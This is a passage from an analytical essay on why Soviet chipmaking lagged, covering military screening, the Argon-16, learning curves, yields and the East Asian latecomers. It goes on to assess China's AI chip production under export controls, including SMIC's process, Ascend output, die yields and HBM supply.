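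Soviet part numbers reflected this division. The K in K580 marked a chip for general use, and a number without the K marked one for harsher conditions that had passed military acceptance. Both kinds could come from the same production line, as in the United States. *Reliability Screening Procedures for Integrated Circuits* (Gill and Workman, 1966) describes how to pick highly reliable chips from a standard process by extra conditioning and inspection. In the same year Grumman, an American aircraft maker, reported on a screening specification it had developed for NASA.

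How much this selection hurts other buyers depends on how much of the output the military takes. In the following example, a plant makes 100,000 chips that pass the ordinary test, but 5 per cent of them are weak. The inspectors' tests reject 90 per cent of the weak chips and, because the limits are strict, 30 per cent of the sound ones. Civilian users get everything the inspectors reject or never test.

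| Chips tested for the military | Chips accepted | Weak among those accepted | Weak among civilian chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 5% |
| 30,000 | 20,100 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| 100,000 | 67,000 | 0.7% | 13.6% |

In the middle case, the armed forces get chips about eight times better than those civilians get, yet civilian chips are hardly worse than they would be without any inspection. Military selection can explain very poor civilian chips only if the inspectors checked most of the output, and the military share of Soviet chip production is unknown.

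### The Argon-16

The best evidence for good Soviet chips comes from the space programme. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, chief designer of the R-20, later also oversaw the Argon computers, which steered spacecraft. In *Interview with Viktor Przhiyalkovsky* (Gerovitch, 2014), he says that the military controlled quality in the space programme and set higher standards than usual for its chips. An Argon-16 flew on the Mir space station for 14 years without a breakdown. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Argon-16 Computer*, no system failure was noted in 25 years of service.

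The Argon-16 could keep working when some of its chips failed. It contained three identical channels and compared their results at eight stages. If one channel disagreed, the machine discarded its result and passed the majority's answer to all three. If each channel has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a mission, and the machine compares results only at the end, the chance that at least two channels fail, and the computer with them, is 2.8 per cent. If the faults are spread evenly over eight stages, with a comparison after each, the computer's chance of failure drops to 0.4 per cent, because two faults cause a failure only when they occur in different channels at the same stage.

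Przhiyalkovsky told Gerovitch that the system accumulated up to 50 malfunctions over a long period and still worked. He also recalled that another Argon, on an Almaz military station, had only two channels and a module failed in each. The crew got it working again with a new connector that joined the working parts. He was speaking about his own institute's products, but he volunteered these faults.

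Selection and triple channels can hide bad chips, but neither can make a chip last 14 years, so the best Soviet chips must have been durable. The Argon-16 needed few of them. The factory built only 380 of the computers, from simple logic chips, so it could be selective. The Elbrus-2 also served mainly military customers, but despite this priority it did not get reliable chips until 1989. It needed large numbers of the fastest type the industry could make, and inspectors have little to choose from when a plant can barely produce a chip.

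Reliability of this kind was expensive and made designs hard to change. Another military model, the Argon-15, went into more than 50 defence systems but never reached civilian users because the military's standards made it cost too much. The Argon-16's engineers considered a more modern way of connecting its circuit boards but gave up the idea because they would have had to repeat the whole cycle of tests. The 70-kilogram Argon-16 was still flying in 2002, although Przhiyalkovsky thought a modern version could weigh a tenth as much. The electronics industry had stopped making its chips by then, and he did not know where the builders were finding them.

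## Learning from production, and latecomers that caught up

Careful selection, as was done for the Argon-16, finds the good chips a plant has already made. The next batch will be no better unless someone works out why the other chips failed. Engineers at plants everywhere do this by repeatedly testing the dies, finding the fault that ruins most of them, changing a step in the process, and running more wafers to see whether the change helped.

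Engineers can raise yield the most by first finding the fault that ruins the most dies. Suppose that pinholes ruin 60 per cent of a plant's dies, misalignment 40 per cent and everything else 17 per cent, independently of each other. The yield is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.83, or 20 per cent. Halving the losses from pinholes would raise it to 35 per cent, while halving the losses from everything else would raise it to only 22 per cent.

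Faults are easier to find in a plant that makes a lot of chips. According to the CIA's 1985 assessment, major American manufacturers credited much of their high yields to their very large output, because it quickly exposed the steps that caused most rejects.

Engineers at a high-volume plant can also tell sooner whether a remedy works. Suppose a new rinse is expected to raise the yield from 20 to 22 per cent, in a plant where wafer yields have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The engineer needs about 200 wafers with the old rinse and 200 with the new one for the expected gain to be twice the standard error of the comparison. A plant that starts 1,000 wafers a week can start those 400 in less than three days, but one that starts 20 a week needs 20 weeks. By then a furnace tube may have worn or a new batch of acid may have arrived, so the engineer can't be sure what changed the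 yield.

### How fast costs fall

Economists usually describe the result of this loop with a learning curve, in which the cost c of a chip depends on Q, the number its maker has produced so far:

c = aQ^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first chip and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, which economists call a learning rate of 20 per cent.

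For years the usual estimate of the learning rate for chips was 28 per cent. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a US Commerce Department study that compared the average price of integrated circuits with total output from 1964 to 1975. That comparison combined all kinds of chips and treated prices as costs, although prices also fall when competition reduces profit margins.

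Irwin and Klenow used quarterly sales from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAMs, the standard working memory of computers. They had no data on the companies' costs, so they inferred them. If each company chooses its output in view of what its rivals make, its cost for one more chip is

c = p(1 − s/e)

where p is the market price, s is the company's share of the market, and e is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Irwin and Klenow took e to be 1.8, so a company with 18 per cent of the market had costs of 90 per cent of the price. They also allowed for companies that sell early chips at a loss to gain experience.

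Each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 20 per cent on average, with a range of 10 to 27 per cent across generations of chip. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more, and it hardly mattered whether the rival was foreign. Experience with one generation helped little with the next.

Later studies broadly agree on the rate but differ on some details. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip and also found that companies learned mostly from their own output, but that experience did carry over between chip generations. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning once it accounts for companies making several kinds of DRAM at once, and finds that companies learn most early in a product's life. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024),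 in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a rate of about 22 per cent for foundries.

Nile Hatch and David Mowery measured defects instead of inferring costs from prices, using data from a University of California, Berkeley, study of chip plants around the world. Their *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) concludes that plants learn through deliberate work and that volume alone does not improve them. Introducing a new process drew engineers away from improving the older processes in the same plant. Some knowledge was also lost in the move from the development line to the factory, but plants did better if the two were close together and had the same machines. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" was based on the same reasoning.

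Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, also report that plants that began a new process with many defects rarely caught up with those that began with few, especially when the circuit lines were very fine. One factory manager told them that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve", a module being a group of related process steps.

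### What small output cost the Soviet Union

The CIA guessed that Soviet microprocessor output in 1983 was 1/100 to 1/1,000 of the 60 million shipped elsewhere. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the learning curve, of how many times more a Soviet chip would have cost to make if both sides were on the same curve.

| Cost reduction per doubling | Output 100 times smaller | Output 1,000 times smaller |
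|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 27% | 8.1 | 23 |

At the average rate of 20 per cent, the Soviet chip would have cost roughly four to nine times as much. This estimate uses one year's output in place of each side's cumulative output. Intel released the first microprocessor in 1971 and most of the Soviet copies appeared from 1977 on, so the gap in cumulative output was probably wider than the gap in annual output.

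But the comparison is also unfair to the Soviet side, because the 60 million chips came from many companies, none of which had all that experience. Suppose there were 20 companies of equal output, and each learned 30% as much from a rival's chip as from its own, which is close to Irwin and Klenow's estimate. Each company would have had experience equivalent to making 20 million chips, 3 million from its own output and 17 million from its rivals'. If Soviet plants pooled their experience completely but learned nothing from abroad, their chips would have cost between three and six and a half times as much as those companies' chips.

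If the Soviet plants had learned from foreign output as easily as an American company did, their chips would have been only 3 or 4 per cent more expensive by the same formula. It is hard to believe that such a small producer could learn so easily, since a plant needs some volume of its own to apply what others have learned. Still, the result suggests that being cut off from other chipmakers could matter more than small output.

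Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the lessons spread. Engineers changing jobs, joint ventures and informal talk are possible routes, and Soviet plants had little access to any of them. Tsvetov, the Svetlana engineer, told the Computer History Museum that American technical journals were his colleagues' main source of knowledge. He attended conferences in Boston, England and Japan, but said that most people sent abroad were senior officials who did not design anything.

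Soviet industry also divided its small output among many products. If it made 600,000 microprocessors a year, split evenly among the 20 types the CIA had identified, it would have made only 30,000 of each. According to Tsvetov, about ten design bureaus each copied three to six chips from a single Texas Instruments logic family. Where experience with one product carries over poorly to another, dividing production this way wastes much of that experience.

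The gap in output dated back to at least the early 1970s. *Причины системных проблем в развитии радиоэлектронной и электронной промышленности России* (Brykin, 2021), a Russian economist's history of the industry, puts American production of integrated circuits in 1969 at 350 million. That is nearly eight times the 45 million single-piece circuits that the CIA estimated the Soviet Union made in 1972.

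The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) cites an estimate that the Soviet chip industry could have produced more than ten times as much in the same factory space with American processes and equipment. The agency didn't give the calculation behind the estimate. If the estimate is about right, the Soviet Union had plenty of factory space but used it poorly.

### Where the loop broke

According to the CIA's 1987 study, American executives gave most weight to technical knowledge and information about customers, and very little to obtaining materials, while Soviet managers spent their effort on getting materials, machines and spare parts in time to meet the plan. The ministry judged them mainly on monthly quotas, so they preferred long runs of the same product and as few changes as possible.

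In a made-up example, a line produces 10,000 good chips a month. Stopping it for a week to change a furnace step loses 2,500 chips, but the higher yield then adds 1,000 a month, so the plant recovers the loss in two and a half months. A private owner would stop the line, but a Soviet director who did so would miss the month's quota and lose the bonus. Planners usually set the next target a little above the previous year's output, so the extra 1,000 chips a month would become part of the new minimum.

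A machine-tool plant in Ivanovo shows that this could be a real penalty. In the early 1970s its director decided to make computer-controlled machines without full approval from the ministry. The plant became the most advanced of its kind in the country, but in the second half of the decade it lost 2 million roubles in incentive funds, its engineers lost 1,800 roubles each in bonuses, and half the staff left. The plant didn't make chips. Its director had also broken budget rules, so an innovator who followed the rules might have lost less.

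Soviet inspection methods also did little to improve the process. Brykin writes that American and Japanese plants came to certify a whole process as stable and then test samples from it, while Soviet plants went on checking every batch. Brykin also writes that military inspectors picked out usable parts at yields close to 1 or 2 per cent, against more than 90 per cent in large American and Japanese plants, but gives no product, date or source for these figures. The Soviet figure is far below Lukanov's 15 to 30 per cent and may count only parts that met military standards. Whatever the exact yield, throwing out a bad chip protects the customer, but the fault will return in the next batch unless an engineer learns what caused it.

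In both of its studies, the CIA blamed the separation of design institutes from factories. Chips often did move from an institute to a distant plant, as the SN-51 copies moved from Pulsar to Fryazino. The Berkeley results support this explanation, since plants near their development lines did better. Yet Tsvetov said that design bureaus usually belonged to plants, as his own did. Moscow decided what each bureau should design, but the bureau's engineers worked closely with the production staff. The two groups also blamed each other when a chip failed, as his American interviewer said engineers at Intel did.

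So Svetlana had much of the arrangement that Hatch and Mowery would later recommend. If it also took the two or three years that Tsvetov gave for getting from design to mass production, compared with half a year in America, distance between designers and factory can't explain the delay. The CIA estimated that an earlier stage, adapting an American chip and starting pilot production, took Soviet engineers at least three years.

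A Soviet plant lost less from a slow start than a Western one did. Appleyard and colleagues calculated what eight producers of a 4-megabit memory chip lost by entering the market late and by starting with poor yields. Poor yields could double the cost of a chip, but late entry lost them even more money because prices fell so fast. The Soviet state set prices, so a late plant's income did not shrink in the same way. The armed forces wanted new chips quickly, but according to the CIA they often put these chips into weapons while the plant was still making prototypes. A plant could therefore satisfy its most powerful customer before it had learned to make the chip in quantity.

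### Three countries that also began with foreign designs

Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all built their chip industries on American designs. They received far more than the designs.

| | Source of the design | People and training | Machines | Early customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copies of the SN-51, from 1962 | Samples | Study visits | Mostly home-made | Soviet equipment makers |
| Japan, 1950s to 1970s | Licences from major American firms | Engineers at established electronics companies | Imported and Japanese | Japanese electronics companies, later the world market |
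| Taiwan, from 1976 | Licence for RCA's process | More than 30 engineers trained at RCA | Imported for a new plant | Makers of watches |
| Samsung, from 1983 | Licence from Micron | Training at Micron, Koreans with experience in America | Imported | World computer market |

Taiwan's case comes closest to testing what training adds. Its economics minister, Y. S. Sun, planned the project with Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. The two men decided that Taiwan needed to acquire American technology and that Chinese engineers working in American companies could help, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government laboratory, signed a licence with RCA in March 1976, and 19 engineers left for the United States in April, according to the IT History Society's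 *Chintay Shih*.

Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts the cost at $10 million and the training at a year. More than 30 engineers eventually went to four RCA sites, where they learned mask design, wafer processing, testing and packaging. Most had already worked in Taiwan's electronics industry, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). Meanwhile, ITRI built a demonstration plant in Taiwan. A participant told the Computer History Museum (2012) that the aim was to transfer a whole industrial technology, not only to do research.

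Chintay Shih, one of the trainees and the plant's first manager, told Taiwan Today that his job was to absorb RCA's knowledge and turn it into standard procedures that would work in Taiwan. The plant began its pilot run at the end of 1977. Asterisk reports that the plant's yield reached 70 per cent within six months, compared with 50 per cent at RCA's factories, and that it made more than a million chips in 1978, mainly for watches.

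The comparison with RCA is less impressive than it looks, partly because watch chips were small. By the Poisson formula, a plant that gets a 50 per cent yield on one chip would get about 70 per cent on a chip half the area. Shih remembered that it took "a few years" to pass RCA, and the process was behind the best of its day. But even matching RCA's yield would have been remarkable for a new plant. Engineers at Pulsar had needed three years just to start pilot production from samples.

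The Soviet Union's Yerevan memory plant also had foreign machines and documents, yet it produced very little at first. The contrast can't show how much training alone helped, because the plants made different products and Taiwan could import its silicon and chemicals, while Yerevan used Soviet metal. The people ITRI trained took their experience to other companies. One became chairman of United Microelectronics, Taiwan's first foundry, and another became vice-chairman of TSMC, now the world's largest foundry.

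South Korea's government named semiconductors as a strategic industry in its plan for 1977–81, when income per head was $459, about the same as in Guatemala. It set up a research institute, protected the home market and paid for most of the early research. Goldberg and colleagues recount that the country's three large chip companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985 and bought companies in the United States. Japanese firms shared much less with them than American firms did, because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

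Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit memory chip from Micron in 1983 and had its own version working by the end of the year. According to the Zelenograd veterans, the Soviet plant Angstrem had put a chip of that size on the market in 1979. Yet in 1987 the CIA reported that Soviet industry was still working to raise its low yields on 64-kilobit chips and had only just begun series production of the next size up. By the second half of 1988, Samsung was one of the world's six largest producers of 1-megabit chips, which hold 16 times as much as 64-kilobit chips.

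Even if Angstrem's date is two or three years too early, the lack of a working chip does not explain why the Soviet Union fell behind Samsung. Samsung could buy the machines it needed to expand, hire Koreans who had worked in American companies, and sell abroad as much as it could make. When memory prices collapsed in 1985, the conglomerate it belonged to was rich enough to cover its losses, so Samsung kept producing and gaining experience.

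Japan started earliest and had the strongest electronics companies of the three. In the 1950s its Ministry of International Trade and Industry decided which companies could license foreign technology and guaranteed the payments. In 40 per cent of cases it also forced changes to the terms in the Japanese company's favour. American firms were willing to license partly because Japan would not let them invest there directly. Later the state-owned telephone company, NTT, passed designs and production methods for 64- and 256-kilobit memory chips to other Japanese firms at little cost.

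Irwin and Klenow cite estimates that Japanese and American makers of 16-kilobit memory chips both began in 1978 with yields of about 2 per cent. By 1982 the Japanese had reached 39 per cent and the Americans 26. These yields come from a model fitted to market data, not from factory records. Irwin and Klenow found no sign in their own data that Japanese companies learned faster per chip, though Gruber found some evidence of this for another kind of memory. Either way, Japanese companies improved their yields by repeatedly making chips, finding faults and adjusting the process on their own production lines, long after they had the foreign designs.

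### Copying, planning, money and isolation

Tsvetov called copying one of the most serious reasons Soviet industry was always behind. His military customers wanted exact copies of American parts, so work on each copy had to wait for the original. The CIA agreed that dependence on copying guaranteed the United States a lead of more than three years. This delay explains why Soviet chips appeared late, but not why the industry made so few of them afterwards. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also started with other people's designs, but they caught up.

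Copying may have done more harm by displacing Soviet designs. From 1973 to 1979 Tsvetov's bureau developed a family of microcomputers with their own instruction set, the list of commands a processor can carry out. The first used four chips and the last only one. Several hundred customers bought them, and Tsvetov believed that the single-chip model of 1979 matched a comparable Texas Instruments part. The ministry then stopped the work, which Tsvetov called the main pain of his life, because it had decided that everyone should use the instruction set of Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker.

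The official responsible argued that the country could not support several instruction sets at once. This was a fair argument because each set needs its own software, and by Tsvetov's account Intel's set later became the standard. Soviet leaders had made a similar choice in 1967, when they based a common family of large computers on IBM's System/360, for which a great deal of software existed. Brykin considers the 1967 choice a strategic mistake. The CIA noted that the Soviets took longer to copy the System/360 than IBM had taken to develop it.

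Central planning is a more convincing explanation for the broken loop, but state direction in general is not. Officials in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei chose technologies, protected markets and paid for research. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that government support was essential in the early years of all three industries. But the companies still had to sell their chips, at prices that fell every year, to customers who could buy elsewhere, whereas a Soviet enterprise had met its obligation once the product left the factory.

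The role of weak civilian demand is harder to judge. Military orders can start a chip industry. The American armed forces bought 72 per cent of the country's integrated circuits in 1965. American plants then found much larger civilian markets, and the military could select its parts from big production runs. Brykin argues that Soviet plants never had this option, because the defence ministry kept asking for new parts in small numbers. But Soviet civilian users wanted more electronics than they could get. In the first three and a half years of the 1986–90 plan, three ministries made 291,300 personal computers, only 26 per cent of their target. This unmet demand gave plants no extra income or freedom to expand.

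Brykin also blames a lack of money. In 1978 the Zelenograd centre drew up a programme to re-equip the industry, but investment went to land improvement and buildings for the 1980 Olympics, and the government approved only a much smaller version several years later. Brykin dates the growing lag from this decision. Chip plants needed new machines every three to five years, so the delay must have hurt. But it can't explain the seven years between American and Soviet production of the SN-51, or the collapse at Mikron in 1975.

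Isolation is the explanation that best fits the comparison. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that had developed without substantial foreign technology, and other companies' experience also plays a large part in the simple learning calculation. But Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were all American allies with private companies and export markets. They differed from the Soviet Union in isolation, planning and demand at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the Soviet failure.

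Many Russian accounts deny that the Soviet industry could only imitate. Brykin says that Soviet microelectronics was at world level in its early years, with designs that had no direct foreign counterpart, and that by the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union made practically every kind of electronic device itself. Brykin quotes Zhores Alferov, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize for work on semiconductors, as ranking the country third in the world in electronics. That ranking is compatible with the CIA's figures, since a country can rank third and still make a small fraction of what the first two make.

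Svetlana's analog switches, chips that turn signals on and off, are better evidence for the Russian case than a ranking is. Tsvetov's engineers reproduced only the function of the American parts and designed the circuits themselves. In 2012, when Tsvetov was interviewed, Svetlana was still selling the switches at a profit, by his account to hundreds of customers. The chips it had once copied were by then cheaper to buy abroad than to make.

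## China's AI chips under export controls

Chinese companies design their own AI chips, so they don't need to copy American ones. Huawei, a telecommunications company based in Shenzhen, develops the Ascend series, and Cambricon, MetaX and others have competing designs. Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers. It was among the first to use TSMC's 5-nanometre process, alongside Apple, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a laboratory study of a recent Huawei phone chip.

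The layout of a chip from Nvidia, the American market leader, would be of little use to these companies. Nvidia lays out its newest chips for a TSMC process that fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the best Chinese process, so no factory in China could print them. American policy targets this difficulty in manufacturing. Since October 2022 the United States, joined by the Netherlands and Japan, has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, design software and the machines needed to make such chips. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip package.

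### What China makes in late 2026

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has the country's most advanced chipmaking processes. It began shipping "7-nanometre class" chips in 2022, though the number is a trade label and nothing on the chip is 7 nanometres wide. SMIC's third version, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is slightly more than TSMC's N6, a process from 2020, and about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, a report by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

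Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output amounts to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. The best Ascend does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

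These are estimates, because Huawei doesn't publish production figures. Epoch AI calculated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each source and added them up. An earlier Bloomberg report, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, relied on unnamed people and put Huawei's target at up to 1.6 million dies. Each newer Ascend chip contains two dies, so that would be enough for only 800,000 chips.

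Many of the dies in earlier Ascend chips came from Taiwan. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. They estimate shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, most with one die, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two. The chips shipped in those two years therefore contained at most about 2.2 million dies. TSMC's dies would have been enough for all of them even if a fifth of the packages had failed in assembly.

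SMIC made some of Huawei's dies, but others came from the Taiwanese stock, so the output of those two years is poor evidence of what Chinese factories could do. A Soviet computer built with smuggled chips would have been similarly poor evidence of Soviet production capability. The 2026 figures are better evidence, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of the year. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports MetaX's claim that its C600, in mass production since May 2026, is made with an entirely Chinese manufacturing process.

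### Fine lines without EUV

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV lithography machines, and none has gone to a Chinese chip plant. SMIC uses ASML's older immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water. In a single exposure, these machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart.

SMIC closes the gap with extra steps, called quadruple patterning. The factory prints a set of temporary lines 130 nanometres apart and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Two thin walls of film remain where each line stood, 65 nanometres apart on average. The factory then coats these walls and repeats the process, which leaves walls 32.5 nanometres apart.

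The method makes small errors matter more. If a temporary line prints 2 nanometres too wide, the gap between its two walls is 2 nanometres too wide and the next gap is 2 nanometres too narrow. The STEEL Team and colleagues cut through a Kirin 9030 and found wires that alternated between 21.5 and 24 nanometres in width, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. The walls form only long parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into separate wires, and each cut must line up with the lines beneath it. On the TSMC chip the team examined for comparison, the lines in the corresponding layer were 40 nanometres apart and needed only one round of doubling.

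The extra operations also lower the line yield. If there are 100 of them and each ruins one wafer in 1,000, the yield falls by about 10 per cent. Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, acknowledges that repeated exposure takes longer and costs much more. In *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, he says it suits specialised batches better than high-volume consumer products. SMIC has nevertheless used N+3 for a phone chip so far, probably because phone chips are small.

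SMIC made N+3 mostly with machines bought before the 2022 export controls, plus some Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Its ability to expand depends partly on whether China can replace the foreign machines. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and thin-film deposition. In lithography, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer began producing immersion DUV machines in the summer of 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the planned output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

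Five Chinese machines a year could in principle supply most of the growth that Patel and colleagues expected in SMIC's advanced capacity, from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. If a 7-nanometre-class wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and one machine can make 150,000 exposures a month, five machines can handle 15,000 more wafers a month. This assumes that the machines work as fast and as accurately as ASML's, which new machines of this complexity almost never do at first.

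There is some evidence that Chinese lithography machines work in factories, though only for a simpler type. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, another *Global Times* article, Ma (2026) quotes a statement from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese maker. The company says that several of its dry DUV machines, which print without water and so less finely, have processed more than 10 million wafers and been in working order over 92 per cent of the time. At 150 wafers an hour, 10 million wafers would take one machine about eight years. The claim comes from the seller, but Tsvetov had no comparable evidence for the machines he admired in Minsk, which he had seen only where they were built.

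EUV is much further off. James reports a Chinese prototype that has not yet made any chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is three to five years from mass production according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines use sources of at least 250 watts. The photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long with the weaker source. A machine that would otherwise process 160 wafers an hour could process at most 10. A machine also needs nearly perfect mirrors and a wafer stage accurate to about a nanometre. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is sceptical, as is Epoch AI, which doesn't expect Chinese EUV production before 2030.

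### What is known about yield

Published estimates of Chinese yields are more recent than the Soviet ones but hardly more reliable. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called the yields of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes poor and blamed an immature process, the export controls and the size of the Ascend die. They based their production forecasts on yield assumptions they considered conservative.

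Few yield figures are available for AI processors. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend chips had risen to about 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. An article in Tom's Hardware about Cambricon's production plans for 2026 reported that only about one in five of the dies SMIC makes for the company meets the specification. The rejects include dies that work but run too slowly or need too much voltage, and Cambricon could sell some of those as cheaper products. As with Lukanov's logic chips, little can be inferred about the process from the yield without the die area. If random flaws caused all the failures, a yield of 20 per cent would mean 0.4 flaws per square centimetre for a 400-square-millimetre die, but only 0.2 for an 800-square-millimetre die.

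TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicted that SMIC's N+3 process would have low yields on data-centre dies and would not be commercially viable for them. This was a judgement based on a teardown of a phone chip, which can show how finely SMIC prints its lines but not how many dies it discards. American engineers who opened Soviet chips in 1979 could not see the rejects either.

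In a worked example, Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a Kirin phone die of 137 square millimetres. Under the Poisson formula, that yield implies 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, compared with around 0.1 at a good foundry with a mature process. The table applies both densities to larger dies on today's standard 300-millimetre wafer and allows for incomplete dies at the edge.

| Die area | Yield at 0.1 flaws per cm² | Yield at 0.26 | Working dies per wafer at 0.1 | At 0.26 |
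|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 67% | 35% | 96 | 51 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 51% | 18% | 41 | 14 |
| 800 mm² (near the largest possible) | 45% | 12% | 29 | 8 |

At the higher defect density, a wafer of 910C dies yields a third as many working dies as it would at a mature foundry. The loss is smaller if the defects cluster. In the negative binomial model with α = 2, a process with a 70 per cent yield on the phone die has a 26 per cent yield on the 910C die, compared with 18 per cent without clustering. Designers can also include spare processor cores and switch off the faulty ones, which saves many dies that would count as lost under these formulas.

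### Two dies in one package

Huawei has moved to smaller dies, which suit a factory with many defects. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, contains two of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, and the CIA drew the same kind of inference from Soviet bit-slice processors. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as the way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields.

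With 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, a wafer yields eight working dies of 800 square millimetres. Splitting the same circuit between two dies of 400 square millimetres yields 51 working dies, enough for 25 two-die packages. At a mature foundry, the gain is proportionally much smaller, from 29 chips to 48. Nvidia also joins two dies in its Blackwell chips, but each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The small size of Huawei's dies therefore points to poor yield more than the use of two dies per package, which is no sign of it on its own.

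Joining dies also has drawbacks. Signals take more time and energy to pass between two dies than within one. The dies and memory have to sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, and each part added to the package is another chance for assembly to fail. If a package has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory, and the factory attaches each successfully 98 per cent of the time, only 82 per cent of packages will work. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent for Huawei. The dies have already passed their tests by this stage, so a failed package wastes good parts. For the 910C, these include eight stacks of HBM, which are harder for Huawei to replace than the processor dies.

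SMIC's yield may not limit the number of Ascend chips Huawei can make. If all 1.5 million chips for 2026 were 950s, with a die yield of 35 per cent and a packaging yield of 80 per cent, Huawei would need about 74,000 wafers a year, or 6,200 a month. That is roughly a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Even at Cambricon's yield of 20 per cent, Huawei would need less than a fifth of that capacity. Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

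But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. Both could be right if Huawei has enough wafers while smaller designers compete for what Huawei and the phone makers don't use. SMIC's real capacity or yield could also be well below the estimates.

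Huawei plans to go further by stacking processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking would put more transistors into a package without finer lithography. It also suits Chinese industry, which has long experience of packaging chips for foreign companies and can still buy most of the bonding machines. Huawei has started with phone chips, where yield is less of a problem. If a factory bonds whole wafers without testing the dies first, about half of the two-layer stacks would work at a die yield of 70 per cent. At the 12 per cent yield expected of an 800-square-millimetre die, fewer than 2 in 100 would work. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors made with a much finer process.

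### Memory

Most analysts now see memory as the main limit on Ascend production. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of eight or more thinned memory dies, bonded together with thousands of vertical connections through them. China could buy these stacks until the end of 2024, and bought huge numbers once it knew the rules were coming. Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the rules and when they took full effect. Patel and colleagues put the total from all sources at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

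CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main hope for replacing them. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In October, two unnamed people told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader (summarised in Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). One of the two also said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months.

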